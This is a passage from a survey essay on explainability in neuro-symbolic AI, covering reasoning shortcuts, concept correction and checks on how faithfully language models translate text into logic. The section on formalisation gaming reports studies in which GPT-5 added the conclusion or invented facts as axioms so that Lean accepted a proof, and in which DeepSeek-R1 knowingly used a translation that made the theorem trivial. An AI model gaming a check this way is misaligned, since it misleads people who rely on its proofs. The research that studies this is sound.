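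They argue that a user can trace a conclusion back to the symbols and rules that produced it if the symbolic part stays explicit when the system runs. This trace accurately reflects the symbolic computation, but it does not explain how the network produced the symbols. In the medical example, it shows that "reacted to penicillin" led to the warning against amoxicillin, but not why the language model produced that symbol from a doctor's note. If developers instead build the rules into a training objective, as with semantic loss, users cannot inspect the reasoning at run time.

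The claim about faithfulness is true almost by definition, but the claim about training is easier to challenge. A network trained with semantic loss can output symbols as well as an answer. For example, a driving system might output both "red light" and "stop", and a user could derive "stop" by applying the traffic rule to "red light". But *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a network doesn't use the rules when it runs. The driving system would compute "stop" directly. The user's derivation shows that the answer agrees with the symbols, but not that it came from them, much as in van Bekkum and colleagues' pattern 5a.

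So the argument holds, although a tuned model may still provide symbols that are useful for checking its answers. These symbols need not be worse than those of a network with an explicit rule layer. According to Marconato and colleagues, perfect training with semantic loss has the same effect on a network's symbols as perfect training with such a layer. But the tuned model loses the trace and the guarantee that its answer follows the rules.

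Marra and colleagues call a system with explicit symbols interpretable only if the complexity of its symbolic reasoning is bounded and the network and the rules give the symbols the same meaning. A symbol with the wrong meaning is harder to notice than an overly long proof, and can go unnoticed for a long time.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a system gets the right answers and satisfies its rules, but learns meanings for its symbols that nobody intended. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system with the rule that the car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. Developers train it on the correct actions without labeling which images contain pedestrians. The network may then learn to report a red light whenever an image contains either one, and the car will still stop every time it should.

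If a car's neural network mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, the car stops, and the symbolic explanation is that there was a red light. Every step of the derivation is valid, but the explanation is wrong about what was in front of the car. The error becomes dangerous if developers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians. That vehicle would drive on because it would treat the pedestrian as a red light.

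In their other example, a network receives three images of handwritten digits, and the only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. The network can label every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. It then satisfies the rule on every example without learning to tell the digits apart.

Correct answers don't rule out shortcuts, because different symbols can lead to the same answer. A digit task described by Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, is small enough to work through. A network sees pairs of images showing digits from 0 to 4, and it learns only from their sums. The training data contain four combinations: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums settle how the network must read 0 and 1, but three readings of the other digits fit the data:

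| Image shows | Intended reading | Shortcut A | Shortcut B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum for images of 2 and 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Sum for images of 2 and 4 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

All three readings get every training answer right and follow the rules of addition, so nothing in the training favours the intended one. More images of the same four combinations would not help, but a new combination such as 3 and 4 would, because the intended reading gives 7, while shortcut A gives 5 and shortcut B gives 3.

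Marconato and colleagues describe a general result of this kind. If the rules give the same answer for different symbols, even unlimited, error-free training data and a complete, correct set of rules cannot guarantee that the symbols have their intended meanings. In the driving example, three of the four combinations of "red light" and "pedestrian" lead to "stop", so the system could be trained on every possible kind of street and still confuse the two.

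A network can also satisfy a rule by avoiding its condition, as in the albatross example. Takemura and Inoue remove the labels from all images of 6 and add the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network that never recognises a 9 in a turned image satisfies this rule perfectly without learning what a 6 looks like.

### How common are they?

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) counted the possible shortcuts in eight benchmark tasks and found at least one in every task. Four tasks, including both driving tasks, had at least 10,000, the limit at which the count stopped. Requiring the network to use each concept exactly once removed all the shortcuts from only two tasks. For the driving tasks and two others, the researchers used only two to eight made-up examples, so a full training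 set might rule out many of these shortcuts. The counts also don't show how often networks learn these shortcuts.

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) measured what networks learn. One task again uses sums of handwritten digits, with only some combinations in the training data. DeepProbLog's F1 score for recognising the individual digits was 4%.

They then labelled one image of each digit. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the list for a labelled image becomes that digit's prototype. The closer a new image's list is to a prototype, the more probable that digit becomes, so predictions now depend on resemblance to the labelled images as well as on the sums. This raised the F1 score to 96%. Pretraining the network on the same images, plus more than 150 altered copies, gave only 55%, so the labels alone don't explain the improvement. On a task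 with coloured shapes, the prototypes raised the score from 25% to 94%, but pretraining did almost as well.

The method practically solves the problem for digits and shapes, but it is far from solving it for real driving images. With 126 labelled driving images, the F1 score for concepts rose from 0.08 to 0.16, and the reported spread of each score was larger than the gain.

Most of this research uses images, but something similar happens with text. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compares Scallop, a system that trains a network through a logic program, with a version that prompts Gemini to extract family relationships from stories. In one story, Gemini extracted the relationships correctly, but the program's rules were too limited to derive the answer. Scallop's network invented a relationship,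 that Benjamin is Timothy's son, and the program used it to reach the right answer.

Among the questions that Scallop answered correctly and the Gemini version did not, none of Scallop's answers rested on the true relationships. In the same comparison, 16% of its answers rested on true facts when identifying leaves, and 14% did for questions about pictures of simple objects. These figures don't give Scallop's overall error rates because they exclude every question that both systems got right. Stein and colleagues call reaching correct answers from false facts "symbol hallucination". The term is broader than "reasoning shortcut" because it includes cases like Benjamin's, where the rules are incomplete and only a false fact leads to the right answer.

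Shortcuts matter for the choice of design because they develop when a network learns its symbols by being trained to satisfy rules or produce right answers. A language model that is connected to the solver only at run time has already learned what "pedestrian" means from ordinary text, so it has less opportunity to develop shortcuts. Stein and colleagues favour prompting partly for this reason. On the family stories, prompting was also 39 points more accurate than training through rules. Marconato and colleagues also expect pretraining to help, but they caution that large pretrained models still fail to recognise some basic visual concepts.

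### Labelling the concepts

The most direct remedy is to teach the network what each symbol should mean. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first estimates whether each of a list of named concepts is present, and the second predicts the answer from those concepts:

```
input  →  concept 1, concept 2, ..., concept m  →  answer
```

If the developers have labelled the training images for "pedestrian" and "red light", training penalises the network for confusing them, even when the car's action is right. The second part can be a set of explicit rules, but is often a simple formula that the model learns from data.

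*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes expert labelling as so expensive that it severely limits the use of concept bottleneck models. Language models can generate concepts and labels far more cheaply, but some will be irrelevant or imprecise. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) also avoids manual labels, and puts concepts at several layers of a language model instead of only the last. Marra and colleagues warn that a system that gets its concepts from a pretrained model may also inherit that model's misunderstandings.

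It is also hard to know how many labels are enough. In the worst case, according to Marconato and colleagues, ruling out every shortcut requires labelled examples of every combination of concepts. One of the driving tasks has 21 yes/no concepts, and so more than two million combinations. Takemura and colleagues tried fixing the meaning of one network output at a time until only the intended reading remained. Fixing one or two was enough for each digit task, but one driving task required fixing all 21 of its outputs. The procedure failed on the other driving task, which is puzzling because that task also has 21 outputs, and fixing them all should leave only one reading.

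A model that learns its rules as well as its concepts can go wrong in more ways. The rules and concepts can both be wrong and still produce correct answers because their errors cancel out. Marconato and colleagues report that labelling the concepts helps less here, since a model may learn them accurately and still not learn the right rules.

Another approach is to train on a second task that uses the same concepts. Suppose a network reads images of 4 and 5 as 3 and 6. The sum is still 9, but the product is 18 instead of 20, so training on products as well would expose the error. Marconato and colleagues conclude that, in their small example, only the intended reading gives correct answers on both tasks. However, a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets both 9 and 20, so the second task removes many shortcuts but not all.

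When labels aren't available, developers can train several networks on the same task and compare the results. If the results are consistent for green lights but differ for red lights and pedestrians, users know to distrust "red light" and "pedestrian" in an explanation. Five to ten networks are enough in practice, according to Marconato and colleagues. Training them takes more computation, and the comparison identifies doubtful concepts without correcting them.

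### Letting users correct the concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, a user can overrule a concept and have the model recompute the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a detector that reports dots in an image of unmarked skin. The user changes "dots" from 1 to 0, and the second part of the model predicts again from the corrected list of concepts. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model labelled a picture "barbershop" because it had detected a sign with that word, although no such sign was visible. Setting that concept to zero corrected the prediction.

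*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures the effect for a system that classifies images from written captions. The test used images from the 20 classes the system most often got wrong. Adding one concept typical of the correct class to each caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points, such as from 60.6% to 72.8% on pictures of flowers. This shows that the classifier responds sensibly to its captions. It is weaker evidence of how well users could correct the system, because the experimenters used the right answer to choose which concept to add.

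Correcting a model's concepts can also do harm. *SL-CBM* (2026) reports a test on bird pictures where the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the true ones. Their own model improved, but two others got worse. They explain that correction can do harm when a model has not learned its concepts faithfully.

In the driving example, the car has stopped for a pedestrian, but its concepts are "red light: yes, pedestrian: no". A user who sees no red light changes the first concept to "no". The correction is accurate, but now neither condition for stopping holds, so the car drives on. To prevent this, the user has to notice that the system also missed the pedestrian, and nothing in the explanation indicates that error.

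When a solver applies explicit rules, correcting a fact has a predictable effect because the solver uses only the facts and rules it is given. The effect may not be predictable when the correction is to a concept inside a larger network. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) cites research showing that such corrections may not carry through the later layers, particularly if the model has learned to pass information along routes that bypass the concepts.

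### Looking inside the network

None of these remedies explains how the network produced a particular symbol. To explain that, Marra and colleagues point to methods for studying the network's internal computation. Some identify circuits, the parts of a network that together perform a task. Others train a replacement model that imitates the network but is easier to read. The study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers used methods of this kind.

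Such methods could complete the trace. If a car reports a red light and stops, the proof explains how the report led to the stop, and a study of the network might show that the "red light" output responds to human figures. The proof alone cannot expose this shortcut. But the study adds a second explanation of a different kind, and researchers have to test whether it is also faithful.

Finding the cause of an error also doesn't always make it possible to correct the error. *Interpretability without actionability* reports that methods based on a language model's internals could not correct its errors, even though the model represented the relevant information almost perfectly. The diagnosis may still help a developer, because it shows which concepts need labels. A patient deciding whether to trust a warning about amoxicillin would get more from seeing which sentence in the file the model relied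 on.

### When the proof is too large to follow

Even if every symbol means what it should, a person may be unable to follow the reasoning. Marra and colleagues require bounded complexity but don't say where the bound lies. They also count it as an advantage that solvers can handle problems with millions of variables, which no human could. This advantage is in tension with the requirement, because solvers help most with problems that need a large search, as He and Wang found, and those problems have the hardest proofs to read.

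A proof that something is impossible can be especially long. To show that no timetable meets a school's requirements, a solver has to rule out every timetable. Twenty yes/no choices already give 1,048,576 combinations. The solver can rule out many at once, but the proof must cover them all. An unsatisfiable core may narrow the conflict to six requirements, which is useful to the school, but it doesn't explain why those six can't all be met, and that argument may still take thousands of steps.

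Some systems produce too many explanations. The solvers in Rader and Russo's survey can compute every valid solution to a problem, and a large problem may have hundreds of thousands. Rader and Russo are mainly concerned about training, where so many possible routes to an answer can leave the network with an uninformative learning signal. Having so many routes can also make it hard for a reader to tell why the system gave its answer.

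Probabilities add to the problem. DeepProbLog doesn't settle on one reading of its input. It adds up the probabilities of all the readings that lead to an answer:

```
P(answer) = sum of P(reading) over all readings that give the answer
```

Suppose a network is classifying two handwritten digits. It gives the first a 0.5 probability of being a 2 and 0.5 of being a 1, and the second a 0.6 probability of being a 3 and 0.4 of being a 4.

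| Reading | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 5 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 4 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 6 |

The system answers 5, with a probability of 0.50. The explanation "2 + 3 = 5" leaves out two fifths of the support for that answer. It also doesn't show that "1 and 3", which gives a different sum, is just as probable as "2 and 3". Here the system could easily show both readings that add up to 5. With five digits, up to 6,000 readings can give the same sum, so any explanation short enough to read has to leave most of them out.

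## Does the formal version say what the original text says?

A solver guarantees that its conclusion follows from the formulas it received, but not that those formulas mean the same as the text. Suppose Ana bought her flexible fare only ten hours before departure, and the language model leaves the 24-hour condition out of the airline's rule:

```
Contract:  ∀x ((Flexible(x) ∧ Hours(x) > 24) → Refundable(x))
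Model:     ∀x (Flexible(x) → Refundable(x))
```

The solver will now produce a valid proof that the fare is refundable, but the airline will refuse to refund it. The unsatisfiable core contains only the shortened rule, the fact that the fare is flexible and the negated query. These look like a complete reason to anyone who hasn't read the contract.

Unlike Sun and Meel, who had correct formulas for their puzzles, an airline has no correct formula to compare the translation with, so it needs another way to check whether the translation is faithful.

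### How translations go wrong

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts the errors into four groups. The table illustrates these groups with examples based on Ana's fare.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | A formula has the wrong connective, direction, quantifier, name or negation | "Every refundable fare is flexible" instead of "every flexible fare is refundable" |
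| Invented premise | The formulas include something the text doesn't state | "Ana's fare is refundable", added as a fact |
| Omission | A premise or condition is missing | The rule without its 24-hour condition |
| Induced contradiction | The formulas contradict each other although the text doesn't | Ana's fare is flexible and also not flexible |

Some of these errors block a proof and others make one possible. With the reversed rule in the first row, the solver can't derive a refund and returns "uncertain", which is wrong but does little harm. An invented premise or a dropped condition lets the solver prove more than the text supports, and a contradiction lets it prove anything. Kim and colleagues use the term "formalisation gaming" for errors that let a proof succeed when it would have failed under a faithful translation. The definition depends only on the outcome, not on whether the model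 intended to cheat.

### Code that runs but means something else

Error messages help a model repair code that won't run, but not code that runs but has the wrong meaning. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Draft-and-Prune*. They had GPT-4o write one Z3 program for each of 230 law-school questions and varied the number of repair rounds.

| Repair rounds allowed | Programs that ran | Right answers among those that ran |
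|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 41.1% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 37.3% |

With repair, nearly every program ran, but more than half of those that ran gave a wrong answer. The last row has 21 fewer right answers, but only six programs still failed after two rounds, so most of that drop must come from chance differences in what the model wrote rather than from harm done by a third round.

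*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when models translated 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. Lean can check that a statement is well formed, but not that it means the same as the textbook's. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search for definitions and read Lean's error messages, produced well-formed code for 87.2% of the statements. Only 57.7% of the statements also passed a comparison with the original by two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three people reviewed the 67 well-formed translations that the models rejected, and for 54 of them at least two reviewers confirmed a real error.

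Most of the agent's improvement in producing code that compiled came from Lean's error messages, but the two judges rejected nearly half of the additional code. A model can remove an error by changing the statement's meaning.

Newer models make far fewer of these errors, at least in textbook mathematics, where the wording is more precise than in most contracts. With GPT-5.2 as the only judge, 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5 passed, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 when it translated each statement in one attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the two newer models' 54 rejected translations more closely and found only four real errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was partly checking its own work, though the procedure's results had closely matched those of human reviewers on earlier cases. The accepted translations may contain further errors.

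### Do models cheat when they control the premises?

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a collection of multi-step reasoning questions. The models had to translate each problem into Lean and prove the answer. They defined their own predicates and entered the premises as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A model could therefore get Lean to accept any conclusion by listing it as an axiom.

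In the single-pass version, the model wrote the translation and the proof together and had up to three attempts to get them past Lean. There were three conditions:

- In the baseline condition, the model decided for itself whether the conclusion was true, false or uncertain.
- In the directed condition, it had to prove a given answer or report failure. Each problem ran twice, once with "true" as the target and once with "false".
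- The nudged condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the example that showed a model reporting failure.

Lean accepted 87–99% of the outputs. In the baseline condition, the models correctly answered 85–87% of the FOLIO problems and 70–72% of the Multi-LogiEval problems. When they answered "true" or "false", they were right 94–98% of the time. When told to prove the wrong answer, the models usually reported failure.

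Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 examine 124 wrong answers that came with an accepted proof, and it judged the translation faithful in 95 of them. A valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer, so in these cases either the benchmark's answer is wrong, its premises contradict each other, or the judge missed an error. Kim and colleagues found eight faulty problems in FOLIO, including some whose premises state both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't.

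The hint may have had some effect. In the nudged condition, 17 of the 49 wrong answers (35%) were based on unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of 75 (16%) in the other two conditions. These numbers are small and cover two models over three runs, and Kim and colleagues conclude there was no systematic gaming. They didn't test stronger pressure than this hint.

### What happens when translation and proof are separate stages?

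In the two-stage version, the model first wrote the axioms and the statement to be proved, with a placeholder for the proof. In a second call it received this file and the original text, and had to fill in the proof without changing anything else.

GPT-5 added axioms in the second stage in 107 of 909 attempts. Kim and colleagues set aside two of these because the problems were faulty. In 59 of the other 105, GPT-5 added the conclusion itself. In 17 it added common knowledge that the text didn't state, in 13 an invented fact, and in 12 something that made the axioms contradictory. Attempts with added axioms took more tries on average than attempts at the same problems without them (2.06 against 1.31), which suggests that GPT-5 mostly added axioms after failing to find a proof without them.

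DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second stage. Its errors came earlier, in the translation. One FOLIO problem shows the difference:

```
Premise:      The United States won the most medals in Tokyo.
Conclusion:   It won the most medals in the last summer Olympics.

GPT-5's premise:        WonMostMedalsInLocation(US, Tokyo)
DeepSeek-R1's premise:  WonMostMedals(US, LastOlympics)
```

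GPT-5's translation is faithful, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it without a rule that connects a city with the games held there. Instead of adding that rule, GPT-5 added the conclusion itself as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain", so here the addition didn't lead to a false claim of proof. DeepSeek-R1 noted in its written reasoning that treating the premise as the conclusion would make the theorem trivial, then translated it that way. Lean accepted the proof, the axioms stayed the same between stages, and the answer, "true", matched the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't notice the problem either.

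In another case, from the single-pass version, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge missed that too. Kim and colleagues don't report how often such errors occur, and they could hardly measure this with checks that don't detect them.

These results only partly support the assumption that a system is more trustworthy if one stage translates and another proves. GPT-5's additions are easy to detect, because a simple program can compare the axioms before and after the second stage. They are also easy to prevent, because they were possible only because the second stage had to rewrite the whole file, with just an instruction to leave the axioms alone. In a system like Logic-LM, a solver does the deriving and can't add premises. DeepSeek-R1's kind of error is more relevant to such systems, because it happens in the translation step that they all share.

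Splitting the work also lowered accuracy on FOLIO, from 85% to 70% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 76% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that current models would translate better.

### Making many translations and discarding the bad ones

The same model often translates the same text differently from one attempt to the next. In Kim and colleagues' two-stage runs, "someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" was once a claim about some person and once a claim about everybody. Rewording the text can also matter. Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, found that 37% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first attempts compiled in Lean with the original wording of a set of mathematical statements, and 47% with Claude's own paraphrases. (Claude wrote the paraphrases from the formal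 versions, which may have made them easier to translate back.)

Draft-and-Prune makes use of this variation:

1. The language model drafts a plan in English that lists the objects, the variables and how to express each condition. Random sampling makes the plans differ.
2. It writes a program from each plan, this time without random sampling, and gets up to two rounds of repair.
3. The solver tests every answer option against each program.
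4. The system discards programs that allow no option or more than one.
5. The remaining programs vote.

Step 4, the filter, accounts for most of the improvement. With 20 programs per law-school question, GPT-4 scored 45.1% without the filter and 78.4% with it. MAD-LOGIC, the best earlier translation method in the comparison, scored 53.3%. Extra voting could not replace the filter. Without it, going from 10 to 20 programs added less than one point.

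The filter works because a translation that omits a condition often leaves several options open, and a contradictory one often leaves none. But this relies on the exam's guarantee that exactly one option is right. Ana's question has no such guarantee, since "uncertain" can be the correct answer. The filter also can't detect an error that leads to a single wrong answer. For example, the rule without its 24-hour condition gives a clear "refundable" and would pass. Even on the exam, 14.5% of GPT-4's answers after filtering and voting were wrong.

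Accuracy is no longer a strong reason to use the method with the best models. With ten programs per question, Ni and colleagues raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 83.0% to 93.8%, but Kimi K2.5 scored 95.4% with the method and 95.7% with an ordinary chain of thought. The method also uses more tokens. With GPT-4o, 20 programs took about 125,000 tokens per question, three times as many as 20 chains of thought.

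### Is the reasoning wrong, or only its translation?

When a solver checks a model's written reasoning, a translation error can also make the solver reject a sound step. LORIS, a tool described by Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, helps a model prove facts about loops in computer programs by translating each step of its argument into an implication for a solver to check. In one example, the model argued that because a counter *j* was greater than *m* when the loop ended, *j* must equal *m* + 1. The solver rejected this, since *j* could also be *m* + 2. The mistake was real, because the model had never stated an upper limit for *j*. It added one after receiving the feedback. But if the model had stated the limit and the translator had left it out, the solver would have rejected the step in the same way.

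Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SymDiag*, try to tell these cases apart by translating everything twice. Their system checks a chain of thought as follows:

1. A language model translates the problem and the reasoning into a Prolog program.
2. Separately, it restates each step more strictly, with any hidden assumptions spelled out, and translates that version into a second program.
3. An auditing stage compares the facts, conditions and claims in the two programs. If they differ widely, or if an apparent mistake disappears after a small change that the text allows, such as renaming a variable, the system blames the translation.
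4. For the steps that pass the audit, a solver tests whether the premises are consistent and whether the step follows from what came before.
5. If a step fails, the system reports where and why. It may give a counterexample, a set of conflicting statements or a missing premise.
6. The original model uses this report to correct the step or to rewrite the reasoning from that point on.

Suppose a model generates the argument that Ana's fare is refundable because it is flexible. If both programs contain the 24-hour condition, the solver can return a fare bought ten hours ahead as a counterexample, and the mistake is in the reasoning. If only one program contains the condition, the auditing stage should attribute the mistake to the translation.

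Cui and colleagues tested how well SymDiag separates sound chains of thought from defective ones, using 240 chains that they had checked by hand, 30 from each of eight datasets in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. They call the sound chains "faithful", but the test does not measure whether a chain reports how the model reached its answer. SymDiag's F1 score was 70.7%, higher than that of a language-model judge, a reward model, LogicReward or a check of the final answer alone, but it still makes many mistakes. Removing the auditing stage lowered the score substantially, and removing the solver's checks lowered it most.

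The figures for the auditing stage show that it makes the code run, but they give little indication of how often it catches a formula with the wrong meaning. Before auditing, 20.1% of cases ended in a translation error and 5.5% in a program that failed when it ran. After three rounds, the first figure was close to zero and the second below 1%. But Cui and colleagues count only faulty Prolog syntax as a translation error. Failures of logic, which made up the remaining 21% before auditing, still stood at about 18% afterwards. The same language model also writes both versions, so if it misreads a sentence in one, it may well misread it in the other.

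### Translating the formula back

Another approach is to translate the formula back into English and then into a formula again. If a solver finds the two formulas equivalent, the translation passes. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. When the formulas differed, the system used a language model to identify which of the three translations first changed the meaning. It then repaired that translation and repeated the later ones, for up to three rounds.

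| Rules | Translating model | Model that located errors | Equivalent before repair | Equivalent after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.3% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |
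| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1% | 94.7% |

The equivalence test compares the first formula with a later one derived from it, never with the original rule, so these percentages are not the share of faithful translations. If the first translation drops the 24-hour condition, an accurate back-translation reads "every flexible fare is refundable", an accurate retranslation produces the same short formula, and the formula passes the test. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the test misses an omission repeated in both formulas. If the back-translation and retranslation are perfect, any first translation will pass, however wrong it is.

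Repair can also raise the pass rate without improving the formula a user would rely on, because repairing the final retranslation leaves the first formula unchanged. When Claude both translated and located errors, it placed the error in that final step in 55% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 60% for wildlife rules.

The test does seem to help identify faithful formulas. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing the solver's results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, and so were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four were mostly right, with one detail wrong. The sample is too small to show how much better the passing formulas are, but it suggests that many formulas that fail the test are faithful.

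*FOL-Proof* confirms the weakness in a larger test. It changes one thing in each of a set of correct formulas, such as reversing an implication or removing a negation, and counts how many of the correct and altered formulas each method classifies correctly. LongFaithCheck is the paper's own collection of longer sentences.

| Method | ProofWriter: correct accepted | ProofWriter: altered rejected | LongFaithCheck: correct accepted | LongFaithCheck: altered rejected |
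|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating back and forth | 90.3% | 22.0% | 0.9% | 98.8% |
| Language model as judge | 80.1% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On ProofWriter's short sentences, translating back and forth missed almost four fifths of the errors. On the longer sentences it rejected nearly everything, because even correct formulas rarely came through translation intact. These methods relied on small language models from 2024, so stronger ones would probably do better. They would still miss some errors, though, because a wrong formula passes the check when it is translated back accurately.

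### Checking against the grammar of the sentence

In FOL-Proof, a hand-built grammar of English produces the possible analyses of the original sentence, and a fixed program turns them into formulas. Z3 then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of these formulas. The system accepts the model's formula if one matches, rejects it if the search is complete and none match, and otherwise gives no verdict.

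Comparing a translation against several readings matters because many sentences are ambiguous, and a check against a single reference formula would wrongly reject some good translations. "Every student read a book" may mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book or other. FOL-Proof cites an audit of translation datasets, which found that up to 48% of sentences have more than one legitimate reading.

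The grammar can be too permissive, however. FOL-Proof accepted formulas meaning "no A is P" for sentences of the form "some A is not P". The grammar allows this reading, but hardly any speaker would intend it. If a contract said that some fares are not refundable, this reading would make every fare non-refundable.

The perfect scores in the table also need qualification, because FOL-Proof gave no verdict on 22% of ProofWriter's own reference translations. The ProofWriter test therefore seems to include only sentences it can handle. When FOL-Proof had to approve every premise and the question before a solver could answer, all the answers were right. But the system answered only 25.5% of the questions in ProofWriter, 56.7% in PrOntoQA and 70.2% in RuleTaker, a similar set of rule-based problems, because one unapproved sentence blocks a whole problem. The benchmark sentences are short and regular,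 and FOL-Proof needs a separate set of interpretation rules for each benchmark. It would probably fail to give a verdict on far more of the sentences in an airline's contract.

### Misreadings that the checks share

Suppose Ana's ticket covers two flights, and the contract refunds fares bought more than 24 hours "before departure". The airline means the departure of the first flight, but the language model takes it to mean the departure of the flight Ana wants to cancel. Twenty translations may all contain this misreading, in which case voting doesn't help. SymDiag's two programs may agree on it, and a formula containing "departure of the cancelled flight" can be translated into English and back without changing. FOL-Proof can't resolve the ambiguity either, because the grammar of the sentence doesn't determine which departure the airline meant.

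Someone who knows the airline's policy could settle it. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a system that can ask such a person. Monty translates English descriptions of what software should do into formal conditions. A language model first describes each candidate formula in English, and another call compares this description with the original clause by clause, in both directions. Unlike the test for equivalent formulas, this comparison uses the original text. In one example, the text referred to any valid position for inserting an item into a list. One candidate excluded the position at the end, and the comparison detected the difference.

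Monty also runs the software to see which of the remaining formulas it satisfies. If the software satisfies one likely formula and violates another, Monty looks for a concrete case in which the two formulas differ and asks the user what should happen. For Ana's contract, the question might be whether a customer who buys a ticket 20 hours before the first flight and four days before the second can get a refund for the second. An airline employee could answer this without reading the formulas.

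Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 descriptions for 22 Java classes. With a 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, the share of returned formulas that were correct rose from 75% to 91.6% on one dataset and from 64% to 85% on another. A program with access to the right formulas simulated the user, so the results don't show how well real people would answer. The method also needs at least one candidate with the right reading. If every candidate refers to the cancelled flight, the method never produces the question about the first flight.

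## Is the explanation people read the one that was checked, and does it help them?

Most people can't read a proof in logical notation, so some systems have a language model summarise it in ordinary language. These systems then rely on a language model twice, first to translate the input into formulas and later to summarise the proof, and the solver can't check either step.

Suppose the solver correctly proves that Ana is due a refund. A language model might summarize the proof as "Your fare is refundable because it is flexible." This leaves out the 24-hour condition, so next time Ana may buy a flexible fare on the morning of her flight and wrongly expect a refund.

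### Putting proofs into words

*Δ1-LLM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this last step. A language model extracts a list of statements from a text. A program called Δ1 turns the list into a set of contradictory clauses and derives theorems from them. A language model then explains each theorem in ordinary language and suggests how to remove the contradiction.

Δ1 builds the clauses according to a fixed pattern. If the list contained four statements about Ana's fare, the result would be:

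```
1. The fare is flexible.
2. If it is flexible, Ana bought it early.
3. If it is flexible and she bought it early, she paid by card.
4. If all of that is true, the fare is refundable.
5. The four statements are not all true.
```

The first four clauses make every statement true, and the fifth contradicts this. If we remove any one clause, the contradiction disappears, and the remaining clauses imply that the removed one is false. This works for any list of distinct statements, as long as no statement is the negation of another, so Δ1 never has to search for a proof.

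But it also means that the contradiction comes from the pattern, not the text. Ana's fare has all four properties, and nothing is wrong with it. In the paper's medical example, according to the text, infections tend to raise the white-cell count, a high count often comes with fever, and an infection with fever typically requires antibiotics. A patient can easily have all four, yet the explanations describe a conflict and include remedies, such as a confirmatory test before the system recommends antibiotics. That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from any inconsistency in the text.

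The wording of the explanation can also differ from the theorem. In an example about hospital data, Δ1 removes the clause "if the hospital holds and shares the data, the patient has consented". The remaining clauses prove that the hospital holds and shares the data and that the patient has *not* consented. The model's explanation instead calls sharing without consent a contradiction and a violation of privacy law. The legal claim is sensible, but sharing without consent does not contradict the remaining clauses.

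Xu and colleagues call their approach "explainability by construction", but the construction guarantees only that the theorems are valid, not anything about the explanations. The paper presents case studies, but it does not test whether the wording matches the proofs and reports no results from a study with readers.

### Verdicts the solver didn't give

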